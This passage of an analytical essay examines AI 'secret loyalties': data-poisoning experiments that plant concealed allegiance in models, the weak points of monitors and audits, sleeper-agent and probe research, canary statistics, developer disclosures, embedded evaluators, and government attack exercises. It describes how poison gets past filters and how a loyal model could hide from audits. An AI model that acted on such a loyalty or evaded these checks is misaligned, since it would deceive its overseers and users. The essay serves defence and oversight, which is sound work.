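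The loyalty was also inconsistent, appearing in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations but less often when Petri improvised the conversations, even when Petri had full knowledge of what to look for. Some audits may have failed because the model was rarely disloyal in the conversations Petri created. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behaviour more consistent. This would make the model more dangerous, but an auditor who guessed the right situation could also expose it more easily.

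Each combination of model, method and level had only 30 answers. Zero detections out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, so the results don't show that any one method is useless.

### Looking for the poison in the training data

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether a cheap AI monitor could find the poisoned conversations. They mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary chats at 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mix. All three models still showed the loyalty, in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Each model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, so the experiment tests the effect of diluting the poison but not of using less of it.

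For each mix, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data. The table's last column gives the uncertainty, calculated with the formula the researchers use for their other results.

| Poison in the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Plausible range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
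| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 6% to 79% |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring "identifies poisoned samples reliably" and call it a primary line of defence. Fifteen top-rated conversations are too few to support the word "reliably". The study also didn't measure how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. Random samples of 100 would average about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them.

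The researchers add that even at the lowest share, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. Investigating every flagged conversation would be impractical in a large data set, because the monitor gave its top rating to six of roughly 278 clean conversations, or about 2%. At that rate, a million clean conversations would produce about 20,000 top ratings.

The problem gets worse as the poison gets rarer. If the monitor flags 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of clean ones, and 0.1% of the data is poisoned, only about one flagged conversation in 50 is poisoned. This poison was also easy to recognise because it openly encouraged political violence. The Phantom Transfer experiments showed that attackers can write poison that looks harmless.

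The monitor found poisoned data at well above the rate of random sampling, without needing a description of the attack. Investigators could get more from it by looking for patterns among the flagged conversations. If hundreds of them favour the same politician, that is much stronger evidence than any single rating and gives the auditors the name they need.

### What a blind search costs

If an auditor doesn't know which principal a model might be loyal to, Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal with every plausible condition and looking for a pair that produces unusual behaviour. With 50 principals, 50 conditions and 20 audits for each pair, this takes 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 audits.

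They call a search over even a moderately broad range "computationally prohibitive", which seems too pessimistic for 50,000 audits. At an assumed $10 each, the audits would cost $500,000, which a frontier developer could afford. Running the same audits on an untampered model as a control would double the cost.

Writing the list of conditions is harder. The condition in this study had three parts: the user had extreme tendencies, wanted to act in the real world to help the politician, and didn't appear to be a researcher testing the model. If an auditor had 50 candidates for each part, there would be 125,000 possible conditions, and searching them for 50 principals would take 125 million audits. The search would also produce false alarms. If 1% of innocent pairs look suspicious by chance, a search of 2,500 pairs produces about 25 false leads.

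Security records can shorten the lists of whom a model might be loyal to and which conditions might trigger that loyalty. Suppose the company's logs show that one batch of fine-tuning data, consisting mainly of political conversations, skipped its second review. An executive had asked for the batch, and two employees and a supplier handled it. Investigators might test for loyalty to those four and to the four governments most likely to have recruited one of them, under ten conditions suggested by the conversations.

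| Search | Principals | Conditions | Audits, at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leads | 50 | 50 | 50,000 |
| No leads, and a condition in three parts | 50 | 125,000 | 125,000,000 |
| Leads from the security records | 8 | 10 | 1,600 |

If the company kept the checkpoint from just before the suspicious batch, auditors can also run the same 1,600 audits on it as a control. If a loyalty appears only in the later checkpoint, that is strong evidence that the batch, or something else in the same stretch of training, caused it.

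According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, deliberate tampering tends to leave traces in logs, data, code histories and the differences between versions of the weights. But logs that show who handled the data may not reveal whom they were working for. Logs also won't help with a poisoned web page that nobody in the company touched, or with a loyalty that arose by accident.

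### Examining the model from inside

White-box methods might find a loyalty without recreating the situation that triggers it. One precedent is Neural Cleanse, an older method for finding backdoors in classifiers. It calculates the smallest change that would push an input into each category. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so inputs need an unusually small change to reach the category it leads to. Kwon doubts that this would work on a broad secret loyalty, because the model uses its own judgement about when to act and may have no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

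Later research looked for signs inside language models. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with backdoors, and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Training against the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected such models with linear probes. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Researchers fit the formula to examples of two states, then use it to judge which state the model is in on new text. Lamerton and Roger, who recount both results, note that it is still unclear whether probes would detect a model trained to evade them.

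In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which one group of researchers trained models with hidden objectives and other groups, with different levels of access, tried to find those objectives. Some teams succeeded with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions in that game. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* reports that the auditors identified the objective after finding the training data that had instilled it. If so, the game is as much a reason to keep training data for auditors as to look inside the model.

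The 2026 work on subliminal learning described earlier, including Egan and colleagues' method, is encouraging for simple traits but less so for conditional behaviour, which is closer to a secret loyalty. None of it shows that auditors could detect a model that uses its own judgement to pursue someone's interests.

Kwon suggests several tests specifically for loyalty. Researchers could check whether a model represents a candidate principal differently from similar people, or reasons differently about helping and harming them. They could also look at actions the model considered but rejected. A loyal model must still think about its principal to decide that acting is too risky, and this may leave traces even when its answer is harmless. If a password switches the loyalty on, those traces may be absent until someone enters the password.

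Loyalty may be difficult to tell apart from knowledge. A model will have learned far more about a head of state than about a local councillor, so it may represent the two very differently without favouring either. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, but they encourage other researchers to try such methods on the models they built. Those models would make a useful trial because their loyalties are known and each has an untampered version for comparison.

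### The case that the threat is serious but addressable

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues argue that publicity and market pressure can deal with a loyalty that a company writes into its published rules, but not with one designed to escape notice. Technical researchers therefore have to find ways to detect hidden loyalties.

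They offer two pieces of evidence that the threat is serious. The first is that researchers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss. This is true of the narrow loyalties described above, but nobody in that study built a model that decided for itself when and how to act on its loyalty.

Grok 4, a deployed model, consulted Elon Musk's views on some political questions. This shows that a widely used product can give one person's views special weight without users being told. The case is weaker evidence about deliberate tampering, since xAI called the behaviour unintended, and weak evidence about concealment, since people outside the company noticed it.

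The argument that the threat can be addressed depends on a secret loyalty having a principal, the person or state it serves. Kwon and colleagues point out that misalignment that emerges by accident in training could take almost any form, whereas a secret loyalty serves someone in particular. Defenders can therefore check whether a model favours a named person or state. The Qwen results support this approach, because the auditors found nothing until they had the principal's name, but they also show how little an auditor can do without it.

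*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes building more model organisms, including ones with broader loyalties, and measuring how well existing defences work on them. Kwon and colleagues also want research on how attackers might install loyalties, how to remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger, and how to protect monitoring systems. Monitors need protection because auditors increasingly rely on AI judges. The paper cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier.

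### Whether defenders have the advantage

Banerjee goes further and argues that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He gives five reasons, and earlier essays raise problems for most of them.

Banerjee first suggests that defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could install a loyalty themselves, study the traces it leaves and look for those traces in other models. He calls this a weak claim, and the approach depends on guessing the attacker's method. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that an attacker who knows the audits can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. An attacker with access to the weights could also make changes unlike anything normal training produces.

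Banerjee also expects attackers to have an AI research system do the technical work. The attackers would have to tell the system what they wanted in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor what people ask its AI systems to do. This measure is cheap and sensible, but it would miss an attacker who prepared the poisoned data on computers outside the company, and it depends on people other than the attacker controlling the logs.

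Banerjee's third point is that different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same principal, so a government could have them check each other's work. But he concedes that one company will more likely than not pull well ahead, leaving no equal to check its models. Training one company's model on another's output would also make the two models less independent, since hidden preferences have passed between model families.

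His fourth reason is that companies can lock out the culprit behind a deliberate loyalty, so defenders need to succeed only once per attacker. Banerjee concedes that a foreign state is harder to lock out. It may also be difficult to prove that a loyalty was deliberate. If loyalties sometimes arise by accident, as the essay on schemer motivations suggests, a guilty executive could claim that this one did, and would be more believable if they appeared often in the training data.

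Finally, Banerjee thinks the list of principals is short. He counts about 25 who deserve high priority, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. With 50 conditions and 20 audits for each pair of principal and condition, the short list takes 25,000 audits and a list of 2,000 takes 2 million. Kwon made a similar point about the list months earlier but concluded more cautiously that, although there are fewer candidate principals than triggers, each takes much more work to rule out. Checking a suspected trigger takes one input, whereas checking for loyalty to one person takes many realistic situations and careful comparison with chance.

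Defenders may have another way to detect a secret loyalty if the model needs to recognise its principal to take instructions. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* proposes that auditors impersonate each possible principal and check whether the model becomes more willing to do something harmful. According to the essay, a competent attacker would train the model to ignore obvious attempts, so the impersonation would have to be convincing.

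These arguments make a reasonable case that hidden loyalties are easier to find than accidental misalignment. They don't show that companies can find hidden loyalties now, and Banerjee isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring and logging.

### How likely a dangerous loyalty is

Banerjee says a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if the model is loyal in the way the attacker intended, can hide its loyalty, and is capable enough to act on it. He thinks models already meet the first condition or nearly do, and he is least certain about concealment. He expects models to be capable enough once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors. He thinks secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years, and that an attacker has good reason to wait until then.

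Researchers disagree about how hard the first step is. Kwon expects a general loyalty to need much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch it. A commenter on his essay objected that models have already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so a little training should bring that behaviour out. Kwon accepted that models have this knowledge, but maintained that the hard part is getting a model to pursue the goal in new situations.

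The Qwen experiments give some support to Kwon's view. A simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence made the 7-billion-parameter model declare its love for the politician, worked every time after 896 training examples. The narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 examples to reach a 70% success rate. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour. This is one comparison on one small model, and a better-designed attack might need far less data.

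Banerjee reads the same study as a sign that attackers can install a loyalty without side effects. That holds for the models trained with refusals, but the one trained without them favoured other politicians too. An attacker needs to know which mistakes to train away and may have to test the model repeatedly to find them, which gives the company more chances to notice.

A loyalty planted early has to survive the rest of training, unlike one planted near the end. Banerjee notes that training never really ends for frontier models, because companies continue it after release. Later training might wear a loyalty away, but each update also gives an attacker another opportunity to add one. A clean audit therefore applies only to the version the auditors tested, and the company needs to repeat at least the most important tests before it releases the next version.

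## Judge the evidence that the protection works

Most people who depend on an AI model can't test it for tampering. Customers, regulators and board members have to decide whether to believe the developer, which also supplies most of the evidence. This is easier if the developer makes a claim that could be disproved. For example, a single unapproved edit would disprove "no employee can change the training data alone", but almost nothing could disprove "we take insider threats seriously".

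### What a developer would have to claim

A developer can honestly claim that its filters catch nearly all poison of certain kinds, but not that trillions of tokens of web text contain none. To rule out a secret loyalty, it would have to claim that nobody, including the chief executive, can alone change a model in use, and that auditors would probably find a loyalty if someone installed one anyway. For its AI agents, it would have to claim that none can alter the next model without a person's approval, and that staff would notice and stop an agent that tried.

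| Threat | Claim | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Filters catch nearly all poison of the listed kinds | People outside the filter team secretly plant thousands of varied canaries and publish the catch and false-alarm rates | High scores on the filter team's own test set; suppliers' certificates | Outsiders write poison of a listed kind that routinely gets through |
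| Secret loyalty | Nobody can change a model in use alone | Every change found on the servers matches an approval; testers with an executive's permissions fail to get round the rules | A written policy; a log that contains only approved changes | One unapproved change in use, or an administrator who can remove an approver alone |
| Secret loyalty | Auditors would probably find a loyalty | Auditors find loyalties that another team installed, without knowing the principal | A clean audit by people who have never found a planted loyalty | Model organisms that regularly pass the same audit |
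| AI misbehaviour | No agent can alter its successor without a person's approval | Testers direct agents with real permissions to try, and all of them fail | Instructions that forbid it; good behaviour in ordinary use | One unapproved change by an agent |
| AI misbehaviour | Staff would notice and stop an agent that tried | Unannounced drills, with the time from first alert to full shutdown | Tests on past incidents that engineers used to tune the monitor | An incident that the company learns about from the victim |

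Developers can't yet support all of these claims. In the Qwen experiments, auditors who questioned the model directly found no loyalty until they knew which politician it favoured, so little evidence supports a claim that auditors would find one. The claims about approval are more realistic because they depend on software that can refuse a change.

### Check one control from several sides

Suppose a developer claims that no one person can change its assistant's system prompt. It might first offer a design document that requires two approvals, but that shows only what the company intended. xAI had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, and somebody still bypassed it.

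The developer then has to show that the rule covers every route by which the prompt can be changed. Engineers may forget a route if they list the programs and accounts that can alter the prompt, so starting from the servers is safer. Software records the instructions the model actually received, and staff match each version to an approval. If the servers loaded 400 versions in three months and the approval log lists 397, staff have three changes to explain. The approval log alone would not reveal them, because a change that skips approval is never entered in it.

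These operating records show how the control performed in ordinary conditions, when perhaps nobody was trying to evade it. In a planted test, a manager has an engineer try to install a harmless but unapproved prompt, without warning the people who are supposed to stop it. An attack exercise is more demanding because an outside team chooses its own route and may pick one the company never considered.

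Past incidents can reveal weaknesses that all of these tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of how well the protection works. California has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control". A rival that reports no incidents may have better controls, or may not be looking for them. It is more useful to know who discovered each incident, how long it went unnoticed and whether anyone has tested the fix.

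### How many canaries are enough

A company that plants canaries can put a number on its claim. Suppose a filter misses a fraction *p* of some kind of poison. If its mistakes are independent, it catches all of *n* canaries with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
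3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a company tests with *n* canaries and the true miss rate is higher than 3/*n*, it would catch them all less than one time in 20. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, it therefore needs to test with about 3,000 canaries and catch them all.

| Canaries planted | Canaries missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
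| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |

The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% miss rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one past a control that misses 1% of them, but only about a 10% chance if it misses 0.1%.

After one miss, the company would need about 4,750 canaries in total to support the same 0.1% claim. It should set the number of canaries in advance, because a company that keeps planting them until the result looks good will overstate its protection. It should also publish the false-alarm rate, since a filter that flags everything would catch every canary.

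The formula also assumes that the canaries are different from one another. If staff produce 3,000 canaries by making 100 small variations of each of 30 examples, the filter may catch or miss each group as a whole. The test is then little better than one with 30 canaries, which would support a miss rate of about 10%. Even 3,000 varied canaries provide evidence only about attacks like the ones planted, as the Phantom Transfer results showed.

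Software can screen 3,000 canaries in an afternoon, but a company that tested its staff with one unannounced shutdown drill a week would need almost 58 years to complete 3,000. After a year of perfect drills, it could claim only that staff fail less than about 6% of the time. A developer that claims 99.9% reliability for a step that depends on human judgement almost certainly hasn't measured it.

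### Why finding nothing is ambiguous

Anthropic's review of its post-training data, described earlier, found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a later repeat flagged nothing at all. Either result could mean that the data is clean or that the review isn't sensitive enough to find its problems.

The strength of the evidence from a data review depends heavily on the review's sensitivity. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted 250 poisoned examples in the data. A reviewer who never flags clean examples then reads a random 1% of the data and finds nothing.

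| Share of poisoned examples the review recognises when it reads them | Chance it would have found the attack | Investigator's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 1% |
| 6% | 14% | About 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

The 6% in the middle row is the largest share of the Phantom Transfer data that any of the main filters caught. Finding nothing would remove most of the suspicion if the review were sensitive, but almost none if it were insensitive. The company could truthfully announce the same result in either case.

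The review's original aim suggests it would be better at finding obvious problems than disguised ones. Anthropic set out to find "egregious inconsistencies" with its constitution that Claude could detect. Poison written to look like ordinary short answers wouldn't be egregious. If an earlier attack had compromised the Claude model that did the reviewing, that model might also overlook the poison.

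Anthropic's wording suggests that the first review flagged problems but that other checks had already caught them. This is somewhat reassuring, because when two independent checks keep finding the same faults, there are probably few others of that kind. But Anthropic gives no counts, and two checks that miss the same faults would also agree.

Planting known faults would show how sensitive the review is. Staff should put them in the sample itself, because 300 faults spread across the whole data set would leave only about three in a 1% sample. Anthropic says it did something similar for its tests of finished models, using model organisms to challenge its safety arguments and publishing the findings, though less extensively than it had intended. It reports no such exercise for the data review, which it no longer runs routinely. Even a perfect check against rare attacks will find nothing most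 of the time, so repeatedly finding nothing is a weak reason to stop checking.

### What developers now disclose

Developers disclose much more about internal risks than they did in 2024, but the disclosures cover misbehaving models better than they cover employees or poisoned web pages.

| Disclosure | Who checks it | What the public doesn't see | How far it covers tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | METR, for some chapters | Much of the evidence behind the summaries | Covers sabotage by Anthropic's own models |
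| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's own reviewers; outside assessors for some claims | Material that OpenAI considers confidential | Mainly covers misbehaviour by models |
| Reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Regulators receive them; SB 53 requires no outside evaluation | The regular reports on internal use | Covers models that evade oversight |
| Reports under the EU code of practice | The European AI Office | Security details sent to the Office | Covers insider threats, including sabotage by models |

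A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) apply it to internal deployment in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, where they ask whether a model or an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

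Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to misbehave to weaken as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity depend on access controls and monitoring, so companies have to keep testing those controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that the model lacks a motive to matter most in the long run. Tampering is a particular problem for these arguments, because a secret loyalty is a motive that somebody has deliberately hidden from the tests. A developer worried about tampering should therefore put more weight on evidence about opportunity.

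They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any missing evidence. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the developer left out a test because it was irrelevant or because the result was bad.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed how a developer should make a safety case for training a new frontier model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was unsure it would be enough.

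OpenAI was using safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open how many decisions either body examines.

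OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of their training environments, reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is better evidence than a diagram of the network, because it tests the defences against attackers that improve along with the models. It is less convincing if the attacking model is misaligned, since it could hold back. It also doesn't test whether an employee or supplier can poison the training data.

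### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the August 2026 report, it published its assessment of the misalignment chapter on 20 October and of the automated research chapter on 5 November. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside reviews and has required the Trust to approve the reviewers.

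An outside review depends on the evidence the reviewers see. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Anthropic's February 2026 report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the published report.

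Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its safety roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. Thousands of people could therefore notice a false statement in it, but a dishonest employee would also learn more about the company's defences and their gaps.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard gives customers little evidence about whether a skilled employee could have altered a model. In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the wider policy, but in February 2026 it still described its protections as ASL-3.

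Another gap is that a developer may use a new model internally before its alignment audit is complete. Under a goal that Anthropic has since retired, the official responsible for its scaling policy could allow this temporarily, and usually would. Delaney and colleagues describe a 24-hour review before internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. A quick review is better than none, but a compromised model could start working on its successor before the full audit ends.

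### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost the same wording on internal use. According to Delaney and colleagues, both require a frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard, but a developer must follow the measures it describes in its framework.

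Those regular reports are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that SB 53 does not require third-party evaluation, and that outsiders struggle to confirm a report's accuracy without access to the models and systems it describes. A regulator could therefore receive a report every quarter without learning that an approval log was incomplete.

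The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering integrity, though only for companies that sign it. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. They must also tell the European AI Office how a model is used to develop or evaluate other models, and describe their security measures. Delaney and colleagues think the code arguably applies to internal use, but less clearly than the American laws do. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises it for not defining what that means in practice.

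Delaney and colleagues propose one reporting format for all three sets of rules. It would cover an employee who maliciously modifies a model, and a model that poisons synthetic data or corrupts a grader. If new evidence seriously undermined a safety case, the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator a new one.

Their format has two gaps in how it covers tampering. It leaves out outside attackers unless they work with an insider, on the grounds that an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one. That reasoning applies to theft, but not to someone who publishes a poisoned web page. The format also doesn't require a new assessment when only the system prompt is updated, because the change is considered too minor. That is sensible if the main concern is greater capability, but a prompt edit can itself be tampering.

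They recommend putting details of insider controls in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them to evade the controls. This is reasonable, but it hides the evidence most relevant to secret loyalties from everyone except the regulator. The regulator therefore needs staff who can test the claims in the annex.

How a company interprets the rules matters too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps the company's practices to the Californian and European rules. It covers models that the company has released, but it covers internal models that might circumvent oversight only "in some cases".

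### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and see more than it publishes. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

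OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
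- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that are used only internally.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's work is the most relevant to tampering. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tough tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It can see selected training data and checkpoints. But these questions are about the models' behaviour, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. So nobody outside the company has been asked to confirm that one executive can't change a model alone.

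The rules for talking to staff also make an executive harder to catch. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak with Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who suspected a senior colleague therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without the company knowing. The evaluators also have no access to Slack, the company's internal chat system.

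Even then, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because a finding is unfavourable.

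Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the new terms a retreat from that promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

The terms on which outside evaluators can publish have still improved during 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed in its summary of tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and wrote a 61-page report for the company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose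 what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Under the terms agreed in October and November, evaluators can at least tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions.

Developers still choose who examines them, so a company can replace an evaluator who asks too many difficult questions. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

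### Government-led attack exercises

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise attacks on AI companies' defences. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into training data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would be given some access and then try to sabotage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

The proposal would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. In the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or are designated as critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne base it on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The team exposed such serious weaknesses that the exercise helped lead to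 what became US Cyber Command.

Government teams could put in far more effort than current evaluators do. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, or six person-weeks in total. Banerjee and Aarne describe the attackers SL4 should stop as about 100 people working for a year, which is 5,200 person-weeks, or nearly 900 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because the two researchers started inside the company. Even so, surviving a three-week exercise would show little about a developer's defences against a state.

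A smaller government exercise has already found serious flaws. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought an attacker couldn't use them. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the complete attack worked about half the time.

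CAISI succeeded by combining skills in network attacks and machine-learning attacks, so running the two kinds of attack separately, as Banerjee and Aarne propose, might miss the same sort of flaw. They propose separate exercises because few teams are expert in both. After each round, the two teams should compare findings and try a joint attack.

The machine-learning teams would work on isolated copies of the training systems, because an attack on a real run could ruin a model that cost millions to train. They would start with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then lose some of these advantages in each later round. This would show how much help an attacker needs to succeed. Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that a copy is realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test poisoning of pre-training data, because the poison has to survive all the later training.

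Giving outside evaluators deep access creates risks. Evaluators who work with several developers could carry secrets from one to another, and a foreign intelligence service might find an evaluator easier to attack than a developer. The evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

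Evaluators and developers can reduce these risks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team at Anthropic works separately from METR colleagues on other projects. At OpenAI, the summer evaluators were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the building.

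Testing of the defences by an intelligence agency is a harder case because the agency could learn how to tamper with a model, and a government may itself be the party a model is secretly loyal to. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results and sharing anonymised lessons with other companies. This would keep useful details from attackers, but customers couldn't tell whether a developer had passed.

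The exercises on copied systems are worth starting first because they test directly whether poison gets through and need no access to customers' data or to a model in use. Break-in exercises by intelligence agencies would add evidence about state attackers that nobody else can easily provide, but they need tighter limits. The agency's team could try to reach a harmless marker file instead of real training data, while company staff record every action. An independent technical body could then publish what access the team started with, how long it spent and whether it reached the marker, without revealing its route.
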